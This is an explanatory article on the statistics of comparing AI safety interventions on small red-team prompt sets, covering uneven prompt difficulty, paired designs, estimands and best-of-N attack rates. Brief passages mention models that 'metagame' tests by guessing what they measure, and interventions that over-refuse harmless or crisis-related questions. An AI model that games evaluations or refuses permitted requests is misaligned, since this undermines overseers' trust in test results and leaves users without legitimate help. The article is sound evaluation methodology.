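# Comparing safety interventions on small evaluation sets when prompts differ in difficulty

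## The comparison, and how uneven prompt difficulty distorts it

A safety intervention is a change to an AI system meant to reduce its unsafe responses. It can be a fine-tune (further training on selected examples), a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message) or a filter that blocks certain inputs or outputs. To compare two interventions, developers usually assemble a set of prompts likely to draw unsafe responses and run them under each intervention. A judge, which may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, then labels each response safe or unsafe. An intervention and the responses collected under it make up one arm of the comparison, and the share of unsafe responses in an arm is its unsafe rate. Researchers who study adversarial prompts mostly call this the attack success rate.

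The prompt sets tend to be small. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which tests protective software built around AI agents, has 70 attack tasks in each cell of its main results. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, holds 520 prompts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, at that size, a run with no unsafe responses barely helps to distinguish a true unsafe rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe small, highly specialised test sets as increasingly common. On such sets, two equally good interventions will seldom have the same measured unsafe rate, partly because some prompts are much harder than others.

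### Uneven difficulty

Prompt difficulty means how hard it is to respond safely to a prompt. In practice, it is measured by how often reference models respond unsafely without either intervention, regardless of how difficult the prompt looks to a human reader.

Prompts can differ widely in difficulty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal rates by type of harm for Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The model refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts but only 80.6% of those on violence and extremism, so the share it did not refuse was almost nine times as large in the second group. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a set of 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Overall attack success rates on the unmodified prompts ranged from 31% to 52% depending on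 the model, but reached 80% or more in categories such as adult content. Many of those prompts were barely harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so a high measured difficulty can also mean that a prompt was badly chosen.

Uneven prompt difficulty distorts the comparison when the two interventions are tested on different prompts. A paired design runs every prompt under both interventions, so both face the same mix of difficulty. Pairing is the main remedy where it is feasible. A split design randomly assigns each prompt to only one intervention. This happens, for example, in live traffic, where each request reaches a single version of the system, and when two evaluations draw separate random subsets from one pool of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly covers the second case.

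### Two equal interventions that look different

In an invented example, a team has 60 prompts, 30 easy and 30 hard. Under either of two interventions, A and B, each easy prompt draws an unsafe response 10% of the time and each hard prompt 60% of the time. The interventions are therefore equally safe, with a true unsafe rate of 35% over the whole set. The team randomly assigns 30 prompts to each arm and collects one response per prompt. By chance, arm A receives 18 easy prompts and 12 hard ones, and arm B receives 12 easy and 18 hard.

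| | Unsafe, easy prompts | Unsafe, hard prompts | Unsafe, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 2 of 18 (11%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Arm B | 1 of 12 (8%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

The mix of prompts accounts for all of the difference in the last column, which alone would lead a reader to conclude that A produces a quarter fewer unsafe responses than B. Arm A has 18 easy and 12 hard prompts, so its expected number of unsafe responses is 18 × 0.10 + 12 × 0.60 = 9. Arm B has 12 easy and 18 hard prompts, so its expected number is 12 × 0.10 + 18 × 0.60 = 12. The invented counts match these expectations exactly, so chance variation in individual responses contributes nothing to the ten-point gap. The gap equals the 20-point difference in the share of hard prompts (60% in B and 40% in A) multiplied by the 50 points that a hard prompt adds to the chance of an unsafe response.

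### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Even without knowing about the easy and hard groups, an analyst could tell from the gap's standard error how little the gap means. An estimate's standard error is how much it typically varies across repeated samples. For an unsafe rate *p* measured on *n* responses, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 8.4 percentage points for arm A and 8.9 for arm B. Miller calculates the standard error of the difference between two separate arms as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 12.2 points.

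The 95% confidence interval for B's rate minus A's extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from −14 to +34 points. The 95% means that if the team repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference, provided that the assumptions hold. They hold poorly with only a few dozen prompts, and Bowyer and colleagues find that intervals from this formula are then usually too narrow.

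The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the true rates were equal. In the example, the gap is 0.82 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.41. The result is compatible with a large advantage for A, no difference, or a moderate advantage for B.

Charts can hide this even when they have error bars. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI laboratories commonly draw bars of one standard error in each direction, often without a label. These are roughly 68% confidence intervals. In the example, they would span roughly 22% to 38% for A and 31% to 49% for B, and a reader who took them for 95% intervals would see far more separation than the data support.

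### What published comparisons report

Many comparisons include no measure of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced tests for language models at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample ends in 2024 and covers every kind of ability, with alignment, the category nearest to safety, making up 8.1%. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of responses that pass or fail, and that benchmarks typically publish this proportion without a confidence interval. Of the 210, 94% acknowledge uncertainty, mostly in a disclaimer.

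Recent papers on interventions vary in how they report uncertainty. *PACE* (2026), on a method for restricting what tool-using agents may do, gives point estimates without intervals in its main tables, but states that it claims no statistically significant effect from them. *EvoSafeHarness* reports both intervals and a paired test. *NetInjectBench* (2026) shows how intervals can make a ranking less certain. It measures how often agents that manage computer networks take unsafe actions after reading planted instructions, over 240 attack scenarios. Three light defences have rates of 25.6%, 21.7% and 18.3%, but their 95% intervals (20.5–31.5%, 16.7–27.3% and 13.8–23.7%) all overlap.

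However, a difference can be statistically significant even when the two 95% intervals overlap somewhat. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. The comparison therefore needs a confidence interval for the difference itself.

### How often a random split goes wrong

An 18–12 split might seem like bad luck that a team can reasonably ignore. It is fairly ordinary luck. Let *X* be the number of hard prompts that land in arm B when a team deals 30 of the 60 prompts to each arm. There are C(60, 30) ways to choose arm B's prompts, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items from *n*. To get exactly *k* hard ones, the team must pick *k* of the 30 hard prompts and 30 − *k* of the 30 easy ones. So

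P(*X* = *k*) = C(30, *k*) × C(30, 30 − *k*) / C(60, 30).

This is the hypergeometric distribution. Adding up the terms for 18 or more hard prompts and for 12 or fewer gives 19.6%, so about one random split in five is at least as uneven as the one in the example. A perfectly even split, with 15 hard prompts in each arm, is only slightly more likely, at 20.3%. Splits of 20 to 10 or worse, where the expected gap between equally effective interventions is nearly 17 points or more, have a probability of 1.9%.

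Adding prompts shrinks the false gap that uneven difficulty tends to create between equally effective interventions, but slowly. The table keeps the example's proportions (half easy at 10%, half hard at 60%, arms of equal size) and changes only the number of prompts. The last column gives the standard deviation of the false gap.

| Prompts in total | Chance that the hard prompts split 60–40 or worse | Typical false gap from difficulty |
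|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19.6% | 6.5 points |
| 120 | 4.4% | 4.6 points |
| 240 | 0.3% | 3.2 points |
| 600 | under 0.001% | 2.0 points |

The false gap shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem for decades, with patients instead of prompts and severity of illness instead of difficulty. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* shows that if each patient independently carries a trait with probability *p*, the difference in the number of carriers between two groups of *n* patients has variance 2*np*(1 − *p*). With 30 patients per group and *p* = 0.5, the standard deviation is 3.9 carriers, so the example's difference of six is about one and a half standard deviations.

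*Assessment and Implication of Prognostic Imbalance in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Chu, Walter and colleagues, 2012) simulated 10,000 trials for each of many settings. For a trait that half the patients have, the probability that the arms differ by five percentage points or more was 0.67 with 25 patients per arm, 0.62 with 50, 0.42 with 125, 0.1 with 500 and 0.02 with 1,000. Safety comparisons on a few dozen prompts are at the small end of that range, where imbalance is most likely. A simulation for tuberculosis treatment, *Improving the efficiency of drug resistant tuberculosis treatment trials*, found a median imbalance of 10.4% of the sample with 110 participants and 5.3% with 410, almost exactly the reduction that the square-root rule predicts.

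An imbalance in a trait matters only to the extent that the trait affects the outcome. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* describes a real example from MIST2, a trial that compared a drug combination with placebo in patients with fluid around the lungs. By chance, the treated group started with larger accumulations of fluid (a mean size of 47 against 39), and starting size had a correlation of 0.44 with size a week later. When the analysts adjusted for starting size, the estimated effect of the treatment shrank by 38%, from −12.3 to −7.6. Adjustment would remove the entire apparent benefit in the invented example, because the interventions there are equal.

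### Difficulty and response noise

Differences in prompt difficulty are one of two sources of the fluctuation, and the smaller one in the example. The other is that a model can respond safely to a prompt on one attempt and unsafely on the next, because models normally generate text by random sampling. Miller separates the two sources using the law of total variance. The variance of a single response's score equals the variance, across prompts, of the probability of an unsafe response, plus the average variance of scores for responses to the same prompt.

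In the example, a response to a randomly chosen prompt is unsafe with probability 0.35, so its variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. This is the sum of the variance between prompts and the average variance within the easy and hard groups. The prompts' own probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60, each 0.25 from the mean, so the variance between prompts is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance of a response is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 in the easy group and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 in the hard group, which averages 0.165. Differences in difficulty therefore account for about 27% of the total variance, and the other 73% is response noise, which adjusting for difficulty cannot remove.

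In the example's split design, the difference between two equal interventions has a standard deviation of 12.3 points. Balancing difficulty perfectly, with 15 hard prompts in each arm, would reduce this only to 10.5. Equal interventions would show a gap of ten points or more, in either direction, in about half of repetitions with a random split and roughly 43% with perfect balance. A ten-point gap on 60 prompts is therefore weak evidence that the interventions differ, even after the team has accounted for difficulty.

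How much of the total variance comes from difficulty depends on the prompts. If their unsafe probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller's calculation would assign a third of the variance to difficulty. If half the prompts always drew unsafe responses and the other half never did, difficulty would account for all of it. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's text is, can push a test towards that extreme. In one of Miller's examples, reducing the temperature to zero eliminates the response noise but triples the variance between questions. He advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision, since it also changes the behaviour under study. Collecting several responses to each prompt reduces response noise without changing that behaviour.

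*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same division, into data noise and prediction noise (its term for response noise), and finds that prediction noise is typically larger when two models answer the same questions. Pairing the scores cancels out shared difficulty, so this result does not directly apply to a split design. It does suggest that response noise will be most of the noise left when teams pair their prompts.

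When prompts are split at random, the ordinary standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), already accounts for uneven difficulty, because it uses the full variance of a response, including the part that comes from difficulty. This is why the interval in the example comfortably includes zero. But the interval is right only on average over all the splits that could have happened. Once the team knows that its own split gave A the easier prompts, it also knows that the estimate is biased in A's favour. By a normal approximation, two equally effective interventions produce a "significant" difference at the 5% level in about 9% of experiments with the example's 18–12 split, nearly always in A's favour, and in only about 2% of those with a perfectly even split. Stratified estimates use what the team knows about the split by comparing the arms within groups of similar difficulty.

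### Chance imbalance and systematic imbalance

The uneven split in the example is a chance imbalance, meaning a difference in prompt difficulty between the arms that arises from random assignment alone. Neither arm had an advantage before the draw. *Ideal vs. real*, a systematic review of how trials handle patient characteristics, notes that the expected imbalance in a medical trial is zero, but no single trial will have zero imbalance on every important characteristic. Reviewers often mistake these baseline differences for proof of bias, and *Ten tips for successful assessment of risk of bias in randomized trials*, a guide to a standard tool for judging trials, warns them against doing so. Such differences count against a trial only when they are so extreme that the randomisation must have gone wrong.

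A non-significant difference in difficulty between the arms does not show that difficulty can be ignored. *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials* explains why many statisticians object to testing for such differences. If the assignment was truly random, any difference is due to chance by definition, so the team already knows what the test is meant to determine. The test can also mislead. In the example, one arm has 18 easy and 12 hard prompts and the other has 12 easy and 18 hard. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.196, the same probability as before, and most analysts would call the arms comparable. Yet this imbalance produced the entire ten-point gap. The size of the distortion depends on how strongly difficulty affects the outcome and how far apart the arms are in difficulty, and a significance test on the arms' composition does not measure the first of these.

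Collecting more data does not correct a systematic imbalance in difficulty. Suppose one team tests intervention A on its own prompt collection, of which 40% are hard, and another team tests B on a collection of which 60% are hard. The interventions are again equal and the expected rates are again 30% and 40%, but the imbalance now comes from the collections themselves rather than from a chance draw. With 3,000 prompts in each arm, the standard error of the difference drops to 1.2 points, the 95% interval runs from about 7.6 to 12.4 points, and the p-value is tiny. The smaller experiment was inconclusive, but the larger one appears to give strong evidence for a false conclusion, because the standard error measures only how much the estimate would vary if both teams sampled again from their own collections.

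Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes that readers treat AI safety evaluations like laboratory experiments, asking what each one measured and which claims the measurement supports. The two teams tested their interventions on different prompt collections, so their published rates support claims only about each intervention combined with its prompts. The rates alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from the interventions. To separate the effect of the interventions from that of the prompts, someone would have to run both interventions on the same prompts, or at least know how difficult each collection is.

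## Choosing the quantity to compare

An estimand is the exact quantity a team wants to estimate, over a stated set or population of prompts. In the invented example with 60 prompts, one possible estimand is B's unsafe rate minus A's, with one response per prompt, averaged over the whole set. Its true value is zero, but the team's estimate was the ten-point gap.

The claim that A is safer than B is incomplete until the team decides whether it concerns only these 60 prompts or others like them, how much weight easy and hard prompts get, how many attempts a user gets, and whether to compare rates or odds. Changing the weights or the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two interventions, no matter how much data the team collects. A team that chooses them after seeing the responses can therefore determine which intervention ranks higher, perhaps without noticing.

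Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) concedes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built. According to Ryan's news report on these recommendations, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, one of the three steps that the company wants developers to put first is to define what they want to measure before they test.

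### When two unsafe rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two estimands to be quantities that it makes sense to compare. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that no sample size could fix. The second, measurement validity, requires the measured rates to accurately reflect the estimands.

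A precise estimand requires criteria for what makes a response unsafe, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions of the test, such as what an attacker knows and can do. The conditions are easy to overlook. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that ranks models by how well they refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Its testers reach proprietary models through the developers' own services, but run open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This setup makes sense for comparing what a motivated person could get out of each model, but not for comparing safety training alone, because a developer's service may add its own filters.

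A measurement can be invalid even when the estimand is well chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts on political activities from the 160-prompt set described earlier. The study that introduced the prompts had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented the successful attacks as breaches of OpenAI's usage policy. On a close reading of the policy, a helpful answer would clearly breach it for only one of the ten prompts, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. An intervention that lowered the unsafe rate on these prompts might mostly be refusing legitimate questions. Errors by the judge can also make a measured rate invalid.

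### These prompts or prompts like them

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. Similarly, a team measuring unsafe rates can estimate the rate on its own 60 prompts or the rate in the population those prompts represent.

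The two estimands involve different sources of randomness. If the prompts are fixed, only the responses can vary when the team repeats the test. If the prompts stand for a population, another team would have drawn different ones, so variation in difficulty counts as well. With *n* prompts and *m* responses to each, the variance of the measured unsafe rate is

- for the fixed set: *W*/(*nm*)
- for the population: *V*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*)

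where *V* is the variance in difficulty between prompts and *W* is the average response noise. In the invented example, *V* is 0.0625 and *W* is 0.165. The table gives the standard error of one intervention's unsafe rate if the team runs it on all 60 prompts, assuming for the last column that the team drew them at random from a large population with the same mix of difficulty.

| Responses per prompt | Standard error, these 60 prompts | Standard error, the population |
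|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 3.3 points |

With enough responses, the team can measure the rate on its own 60 prompts almost exactly. But the uncertainty about the rate in the population of prompts never falls below 3.2 points, because more responses to the same prompts provide no information about prompts outside the set.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, points out that intervals based on the ordinary standard error are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because that standard error includes both sources of variation. The guidance draws on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and also analyses them with mixed models. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a reader told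 only that one model is "significantly better" cannot tell which kind of accuracy the result applies to.

In a split design, restricting the claim to the fixed set of prompts barely improves precision. Chance still decides which of the 60 prompts each arm receives, so differences in difficulty still add noise to the comparison. In the example, the standard error of the difference is 12.3 points under either estimand.

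The fixed set is the natural choice when the prompts matter in themselves, for instance when they are known failures that an intervention has to repair. Claims about how a system will behave in use concern a population of prompts, and the formula for these claims assumes that the prompts were drawn from that population at random. This is rarely true, because developers write prompts by hand, copy them from public lists, or keep the ones that worked against an earlier model. A wider interval accounts for chance variation in which prompts are drawn, but not for bias in how they were collected.

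OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed test sets as proxies and calls their generalization to unfamiliar situations a central research question. The company studied models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, acting on guesses about what a test measures). These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test rates overstated the problem. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. A comparison may therefore hold in a new setting even when the rates change, although OpenAI compared whole models, not two interventions on one model.

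### How much easy and hard prompts should count

An overall unsafe rate is an average of the rates on easier and harder prompts, weighted by the share of each in the evaluation set. When one intervention does better on easy prompts and another does better on hard ones, these weights can determine which has the lower overall rate. For example, if A has unsafe rates of 5% on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones, and B has 15% and 45%, then A has the lower overall rate only when more than 60% of the prompts are easy.

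| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Half easy, half hard | 80% easy, 20% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 32.5% | 16% |
| B | 15% | 45% | 30% | 21% |

B is safer if easy and hard prompts count equally, and A is safer if four in five prompts are easy. Neither ranking is a statistical error, because the safer intervention depends on the mix of prompts. A suits a service where more than 60% of requests are easy, and B suits one where the share is lower.

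Teams often choose weights without meaning to, because averaging over all prompts weights each group by its share of the set. A team can instead test 30 easy and 30 hard prompts, calculate the unsafe rate in each group, and combine the rates with weights of 80% and 20%. With one response per prompt under each intervention, the standard error of the difference on those 60 prompts is 7.4 points for equal weights and 6.6 points for the 80–20 weights. Both standard errors are larger than the true differences of 2.5 and 5 points, so a test of this size would usually be inconclusive with either set of weights.

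Records of real use are the most defensible source of weights for a claim about ordinary use. Chouldechova and colleagues contrast harmful requests that users send to a system with prompts that dataset developers list by "rather arbitrary heuristics". A rate averaged over the users' requests describes how often the system misbehaves in practice, whereas a rate averaged over the developers' prompts partly reflects how the developers chose them.

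A determined attacker can pick the prompts that work best, so ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what they will send. For a claim about such attackers, a team might give all the weight to the hard group, where B's unsafe rate is lower than A's (45% against 60%). The weights can also reflect severity, since a plain unsafe rate counts a rude reply and dangerous instructions equally. Anthropic includes the severity of the potential harm in what a safety evaluation measures.

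Many benchmarks give each category of harm the same number of prompts, but this does not make the categories equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that current practice has no principled way to calibrate prompt difficulty across risk areas, and that evaluators often do not try. They compare this to giving a system a novice test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. A higher unsafe rate in one category may reflect only harder prompts, so it does not show that the system is more vulnerable there.

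This distorts a comparison of two interventions less when both are tested on identical prompts, but it still affects the overall difference. A category whose prompts almost never draw an unsafe response leaves little room for either intervention to do better, so it pulls the average difference towards zero. A team that reports results by category should not conclude that an intervention works best against the type of harm where its advantage is largest, because the prompts for that type may have left the most room for improvement.

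### One attempt or several

Most unsafe rates describe a single response to each prompt, but a user who receives a refusal can try again. If each attempt at a prompt independently produces an unsafe response with probability *p*, the probability of at least one unsafe response in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

Suppose A responds unsafely to every prompt with probability 10%, while B always responds unsafely to 15% of the prompts and never to the rest. With one attempt per prompt, A is safer, with an unsafe response rate of 10% against B's 15%. The ranking reverses at two attempts, when A has given at least one unsafe response to 19% of the prompts and B still to only 15%. After ten attempts, A's share has risen to 1 − 0.9^10 = 65%, while B's is unchanged.

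The single-attempt rate depends only on the average of the prompts' probabilities. The rate over several attempts also depends on how the probabilities are spread. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Under this model, the expected share of prompts that draw no unsafe response in *N* attempts is

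Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table applies it to two invented spreads and adds the two extremes. All four cases have the same single-attempt rate of 10%.

| Spread of the prompts' probabilities | At least one unsafe response in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Every prompt at 10% | 65% |
| Moderate spread (α = 1, β = 9) | 53% |
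| Wide spread (α = 0.2, β = 1.8) | 34% |
| One prompt in ten always unsafe, the rest never | 10% |

Such reversals occur in real data. Feng and colleagues compared two kinds of attack on one model, and the kind with the lower success rate after one attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts.

Published comparisons sometimes mix the two estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The paper in effect counted the new attack as successful on a prompt if any of 392 responses was unsafe, but judged the established attack on one response per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe response on each attempt has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts, so the 58-point gap cannot show which attack is stronger.

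A comparison of interventions can contain the same mistake if one team reports "any unsafe response in five tries" and another reports the average over five. The difference between these two quantities also affects how to interpret a low published rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, without any attack, and found at least one unsafe response for 83% of the prompts. The study that introduced the prompts had reported 31% with one response each, although it used a different judge and different sampling settings.

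Estimating the probability of at least one unsafe response in ten attempts requires several responses per prompt. With one response to each of 60 prompts, a set in which every prompt has a 10% chance of an unsafe response and a set in which a tenth of the prompts always fail both produce about 6 unsafe responses, even though ten attempts per prompt would produce failures on many more prompts in the first set. If *c* of *n* independent responses to a prompt are unsafe, then 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*)/C(*n*, *K*) is an unbiased estimate of the probability of at least one unsafe response in *K* attempts, provided that *n* is at least *K*. With 2 unsafe responses out of 20, the estimate for ten attempts is 76%.

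The team can extrapolate to larger numbers of attempts from a fitted distribution. In Feng and colleagues' tests, 100 attempts per prompt were enough to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They warn that the fitted values apply to one prompt set tested in one way, and may change with a different set.

Feng and colleagues think the rate over many attempts better reflects real risk, since attackers can automate their attempts. This is a good reason to use it for claims about attackers, but the single-attempt rate is closer to the risk for ordinary users who come across an unsafe response by accident. The formula also assumes that nothing changes between attempts, which is false if the service blocks accounts after repeated violations. Separate attempts also don't show how a model behaves over a conversation.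 Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model which handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. A team concerned about this needs to treat each conversation as one unit and judge it once.

### Differences and odds ratios

If the unsafe rate is 30% in the first arm and 40% in the second, the risk difference is 10 percentage points. The odds ratio is the odds of an unsafe response in the second arm divided by the odds in the first, where the odds are the probability of an unsafe response divided by the probability of a safe one. The odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 in the first arm and 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 in the second, so the odds ratio is 1.56. Unsafe responses are only a third more common in the second arm, but readers easily take an odds ratio of 1.56 to mean that they are 56% more common.

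The odds ratio has a less obvious property that matters when prompts differ in difficulty. In the next invented example, B triples the odds of an unsafe response on both easy and hard prompts, and each arm has half easy and half hard prompts.

| | A | B | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 10% | 25% | 15.0 points | 3 |
| Hard prompts | 60% | 81.8% | 21.8 points | 3 |
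| All prompts | 35% | 53.4% | 18.4 points | 2.13 |

The overall risk difference is the average of the two groups' differences. The overall odds ratio is 2.13, even though it is 3 in each group and the arms are perfectly balanced. Statisticians therefore call the odds ratio non-collapsible.

The shortfall comes from averaging probabilities before converting them to odds. A prompt midway between easy and hard on the log-odds scale would have an unsafe rate of 29% under A and 55% under B, which again gives an odds ratio of 3. The average rates are 35% and 53%. Both are closer to 50% than the midway rates are, so they are closer to each other and give a smaller odds ratio.

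In this example, the odds ratio is 2.13 without adjusting for difficulty and 3 after adjusting, even though there was no imbalance between the arms to correct. The values differ because the first describes the average over all prompts and the second describes prompts of the same difficulty. For the same reason, two teams can test the same pair of interventions on different prompt sets and publish different overall odds ratios, even if the effect on each kind of prompt is identical. Dividing the prompts more finely may change the adjusted value again, because prompts within the easy group also differ in difficulty.

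When prompts differ greatly in difficulty, a constant odds ratio is a more plausible modelling assumption than a constant risk difference because it never leads to an impossible rate. An intervention that lowers the unsafe rate by 20 percentage points on hard prompts cannot do so on prompts where the rate is only 10%. Analysts can use the odds ratio for the calculation and then convert the result into a risk difference over a stated mix of prompts. For a decision between two interventions, the risk difference is usually the better quantity to report, together with both unsafe rates, because it gives the number of unsafe responses avoided per hundred prompts.

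### Refusing harmless requests

A filter that blocks every message has an unsafe rate of zero. Artificial Analysis balances refusals against useful answers because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first in its index. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants developers to track both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own estimand because it concerns different prompts. A test set of harmful requests cannot measure it, however large the set is.

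Anthropic objects to refusal rates both because refusals make a model less useful and because refusing can itself be a safety failure. For example, a model that declined every question about suicide and self-harm could score well on a refusal test yet leave a person in crisis without support or a referral to human help. On such topics, the evaluation team must decide what a good response contains before it can define an unsafe one.

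Some evaluators merge the two rates into one score. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals because its index covers only very serious harms. A single score makes ranking simple, but the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 10% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones under intervention A, while the rates under intervention B are 15% and 5%. With equal weights, B scores 90 and A scores 85. With 80% of the weight on harmful requests, A scores 88 and B scores 87.

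Separate estimates let readers apply their own weights and their own assumptions about how common each kind of request is. If 10 in every 1,000 requests are harmful, A would give about 1 unsafe response and refuse 198 harmless requests, while B would give about 1.5 and refuse 50. For every 2,000 requests, choosing A would then avoid one unsafe response but refuse nearly 300 more harmless requests. That may be worth it if the harm is a weapon capable of mass casualties, but probably not if it is a rude joke.

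## Testing both interventions on the same prompts

If the team in the first example had used a paired design, with one response to each prompt under A and one under B, both arms would have contained the same 30 easy and 30 hard prompts. This would have prevented the uneven split that produced the ten-point gap. Pairing also balances every other property of the prompts, such as language or length, even if the team doesn't measure it.

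If an unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one 0, the estimated risk difference is the average across prompts of the score under B minus the score under A. An analyst therefore needs to estimate its uncertainty from these per-prompt differences. The formula for two separate arms usually overstates that uncertainty.

### How much precision pairing adds

Suppose that a randomly chosen prompt has probability *a* of an unsafe response under A and probability *b* under B. Let Var(A) and Var(B) be the variances of a single response's score under each intervention, response noise included. The variance of the estimated difference is then

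- for two separate sets of *n* prompts: [Var(A) + Var(B)] / *n*
- for the same *n* prompts in both arms: [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / *n*

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when prompts that score high under one intervention tend to score high under the other. If the team generates the two responses separately, their noise is independent. The covariance then comes only from the prompts' probabilities, so Cov(A, B) = Cov(*a*, *b*), and pairing lowers the variance by 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)/*n*.

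Miller derived this result for language-model evaluations in 2024. He calls the reduction in variance "free" because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. Results from two interventions on the same underlying model are probably at least as correlated across prompts.

In the first example, *a* and *b* are equal for every prompt and have a variance of 0.0625, so their covariance is also 0.0625. Pairing removes 0.125 of the total variance of 0.455, or 27%, which is the share that came from difficulty.

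| Design in the first example | Prompts | Responses | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 60 | 60 | 12.3 points |
| Paired | 30 | 60 | 10.5 points |
| Two separate sets of 60 | 120 | 120 | 8.7 points |
| Paired | 60 | 120 | 7.4 points |

Pairing shrinks the standard error by about 15% for the same number of responses. The rest of the improvement from 12.3 to 7.4 points comes from collecting twice as many responses. Pairing on 30 prompts gives a standard error of 10.5 points, the same as a perfectly balanced split of 60 prompts, because both remove the whole effect of difficulty and leave the same response noise.

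The gain from using the same prompts is larger when prompts differ more or responses to each prompt vary less. Miller illustrates this gain with two models that have no response noise, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. He says the variance falls by one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives a reduction of one half, since 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.

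Covariance can also be negative. Suppose A fails on 60% of role-play prompts and 10% of coded ones, while B fails on 10% and 60%, respectively. With 30 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the paired difference is 9.8 points, compared with 8.7 if each intervention is tested on a separate set of 60. Pairing still ensures that both interventions are tested on the same mix, but A now tends to fail where B succeeds, and vice versa, so the difference between their scores varies more.

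Filters that act on finished responses can be matched more closely, because the team can generate one response per prompt and pass the same text through both filters. The two scores then also share most of the response noise, so their covariance exceeds that of the prompts' probabilities. A standard error calculated directly from the score differences already accounts for this extra covariance.

### A second invented data set

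Another team runs 60 prompts under both interventions, with one response each, and counts the four possible outcomes.

| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| A safe | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 22 | 38 | 60 |

The unsafe rate is 25% under A and 36.7% under B, a risk difference of 11.7 points. An analyst who ignores the pairing calculates standard errors of 5.6 points for A and 6.2 for B, which combine to 8.4. The difference is 1.39 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.16.

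The paired z-test uses the 60 differences instead. Ten of them are +1, three are −1 and the other 47 are 0. Their average is 7/60, the same 11.7 points as before. Their variance is (13 − 60 × (7/60)²)/59 = 0.206, and the standard error of the average is √(0.206/60), or 5.9 points. The difference is now 1.99 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.047 (0.045 if the analyst divides by 60 instead of 59).

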